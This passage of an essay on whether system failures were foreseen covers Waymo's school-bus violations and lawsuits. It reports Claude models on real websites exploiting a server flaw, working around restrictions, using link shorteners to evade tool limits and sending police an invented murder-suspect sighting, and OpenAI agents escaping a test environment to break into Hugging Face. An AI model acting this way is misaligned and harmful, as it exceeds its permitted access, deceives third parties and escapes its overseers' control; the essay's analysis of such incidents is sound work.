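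No published record shows that anyone warned of this particular interaction before the release, but people did warn that the violations would continue. The Washington Times reported that after NHTSA opened its investigation, Austin school district officials wrote to Waymo several times, including a letter on 20 November that alleged 19 illegal passings. Waymo had updated every affected car by then, but CBT News reported that the district recorded another violation on 1 December.

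According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo considered its recent fixes sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. On 12 January 2026, another Waymo car in Austin passed a bus that was loading students. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a different immediate cause. The car was the first vehicle to stop, and it prompted a remote human assistant to say whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on.

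Five vehicles with drivers also passed the same bus. The NTSB published this preliminary account on 3 March 2026, while still investigating the probable cause. The district had correctly predicted more violations, but nothing in its letters suggested that one would result from a person's wrong answer, which Waymo's software fix could not have prevented.

### Unintended actions by Claude

The next case involves a learned model that had also received written instructions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of unwanted behaviour by the company's Claude models on real websites. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, worked around restrictions to reach data, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on a tool. Some of the websites belonged to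 US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while working on example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*, the model's instructions prohibited creating accounts and submitting destructive content, but did not explicitly prohibit submitting forms. This gap in the written instructions was as easy to overlook as a missing branch of a fault tree.

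Claude invented a sighting of a murder suspect and submitted it to the police as a tip through a form. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* dates the tip to 18 July and Anthropic's discovery of it to 28 September. The police system had marked it as spam. Anthropic thought from the transcript that the model was probably creating example content, not trying to deceive anyone. A developer could have foreseen that a model might submit a form it should not, but it would have been much harder to foresee that it would invent a sighting.

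A more complete instruction would not have prevented every case. In another evaluation, researchers told the same model to stop before submitting a form. It submitted the form several times because it wrongly expected another confirmation page. In a third evaluation, an unreleased model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident, the model went to the real website and submitted the real form.

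Anthropic had already described similar tendencies. In July it had disclosed three more serious incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them and a separate incident in British government testing partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It added that earlier system cards, the documents the company publishes with new models, had described both tendencies.

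The government forms and restricted data look like milder examples of the second tendency. A reader of those system cards would have had reason to worry that a model might keep working when it should stop. But the warnings were about general behaviour, and the reader would still have had to work out what that behaviour might lead to on each website.

### Foreseeing a kind of harm and foreseeing an event

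The same distinction matters in a lawsuit about another incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because the company had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

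In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the attorney general also noted that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and alleged that before the attack it had missed or ignored signs of agents escaping the test environment. Such signs are much closer to the event than a warning about a kind of harm, because someone who knows that agents are already escaping has a reason to act that week.

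OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singled it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. If every lab knew about the problem, OpenAI could have expected it too, but a company can know about a general problem without knowing which safeguard will fail. Hugging Face's chief executive called the attack "very weird and unprecedented", which suggests that it surprised him, even if OpenAI had long feared something similar. No court had ruled on the allegations when International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* described the case.

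In a British case from 1963, *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, the court treated these two kinds of foresight differently. Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended, with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords held the Post Office liable because it could have foreseen that a child might be burned, even though it could not have foreseen an explosion. The ruling shows that a harm can be foreseeable in law even if nobody could have described the accident in advance, but it does not bind a Californian court, and California is suing on different legal grounds.

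People can take some precautions when they foresee only the kind of harm. After discovering the incidents on real websites, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all of its internal evaluations. Without that access, a model cannot send a false police tip during an evaluation or take many other actions that nobody has thought to list. More specific precautions, such as forbidding a model to submit forms, require someone to imagine the action first.

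### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, collects public reports of harm and near-harm from AI systems, making cases like these easier to find. Researchers classify the incidents by features such as the type of harm, the system's purpose and the likely technical cause, but their schemes have no standard category for whether someone had predicted the failure.

For each failure, a researcher could record when the earliest written warning appeared, who wrote it and whether it identified a kind of harm, a mechanism or a particular event. Two people should code each warning independently, preferably before they learn what happened, to limit hindsight bias.

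Even a carefully coded database would mostly count failures that became public. For example, a local reporter may write about a self-driving car that passes a school bus but is unlikely to hear about a wrong answer in a private spreadsheet. The number of incidents also depends on reporting rules. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Trump administration officials were now requiring AI companies to notify the parties affected by security incidents. Such a rule could increase the number of known incidents even if the models failed no more often than before. The added reports would still omit failures that developers had foreseen and prevented.

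### Comparing the cases

The written warnings differed most in how specific they were.

| Case | Who gave a written warning | When | What it identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit automation | Sarter and Woods | Before their simulator test | Kinds of task that would confuse pilots |
| 737 MAX | A Boeing engineer | Almost three years before the first crash | The reliance on one sensor, as a question |
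| Robodebt | Government officials and lawyers | Before the scheme began | The averaging rule and its conflict with the law |
| School buses | Austin school district | After the first violations | More violations of the same kind |
| Claude on real websites | Anthropic | In system cards before the July disclosures | General tendencies, not particular actions |
| Attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI | Over nearly a decade | AI-powered cyberattacks in general |

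The warnings about MCAS and Robodebt each named a specific part of the system. This fits the popular claim, because an engineer can ask about a single sensor, and a lawyer can compare a formula with a statute. Nobody could have pointed to the part of Claude that would send a false police tip. Bloomfield and Rushby make a similar argument about safety engineering: developers can understand conventional critical systems almost completely, but this is currently infeasible for learned ones. They therefore recommend surrounding learned components with simpler systems that limit the damage the learned components can do.

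But six well-known cases are not a representative sample, and the two groups differ in other ways. The House committee and the royal commission could demand internal documents, and both looked for people who had raised concerns. Most of what is known about Claude's actions comes from Anthropic's own account. Engineers there may have written equally specific warnings that nobody outside the company has seen, and California's lawsuit could reveal similar documents from OpenAI. The Robodebt warnings are also famous partly because the government ignored them. If it had listened, the scheme would have begun differently, and few people would have heard of the flaw.

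The people who foresaw a failure often could not prevent it. The Boeing engineer did not decide how MCAS would use its sensors, and the officials who objected to income averaging could not stop Robodebt. Whether a system is learned or rule-based, its developer may be surprised by a failure that someone else in the same organisation had already described.
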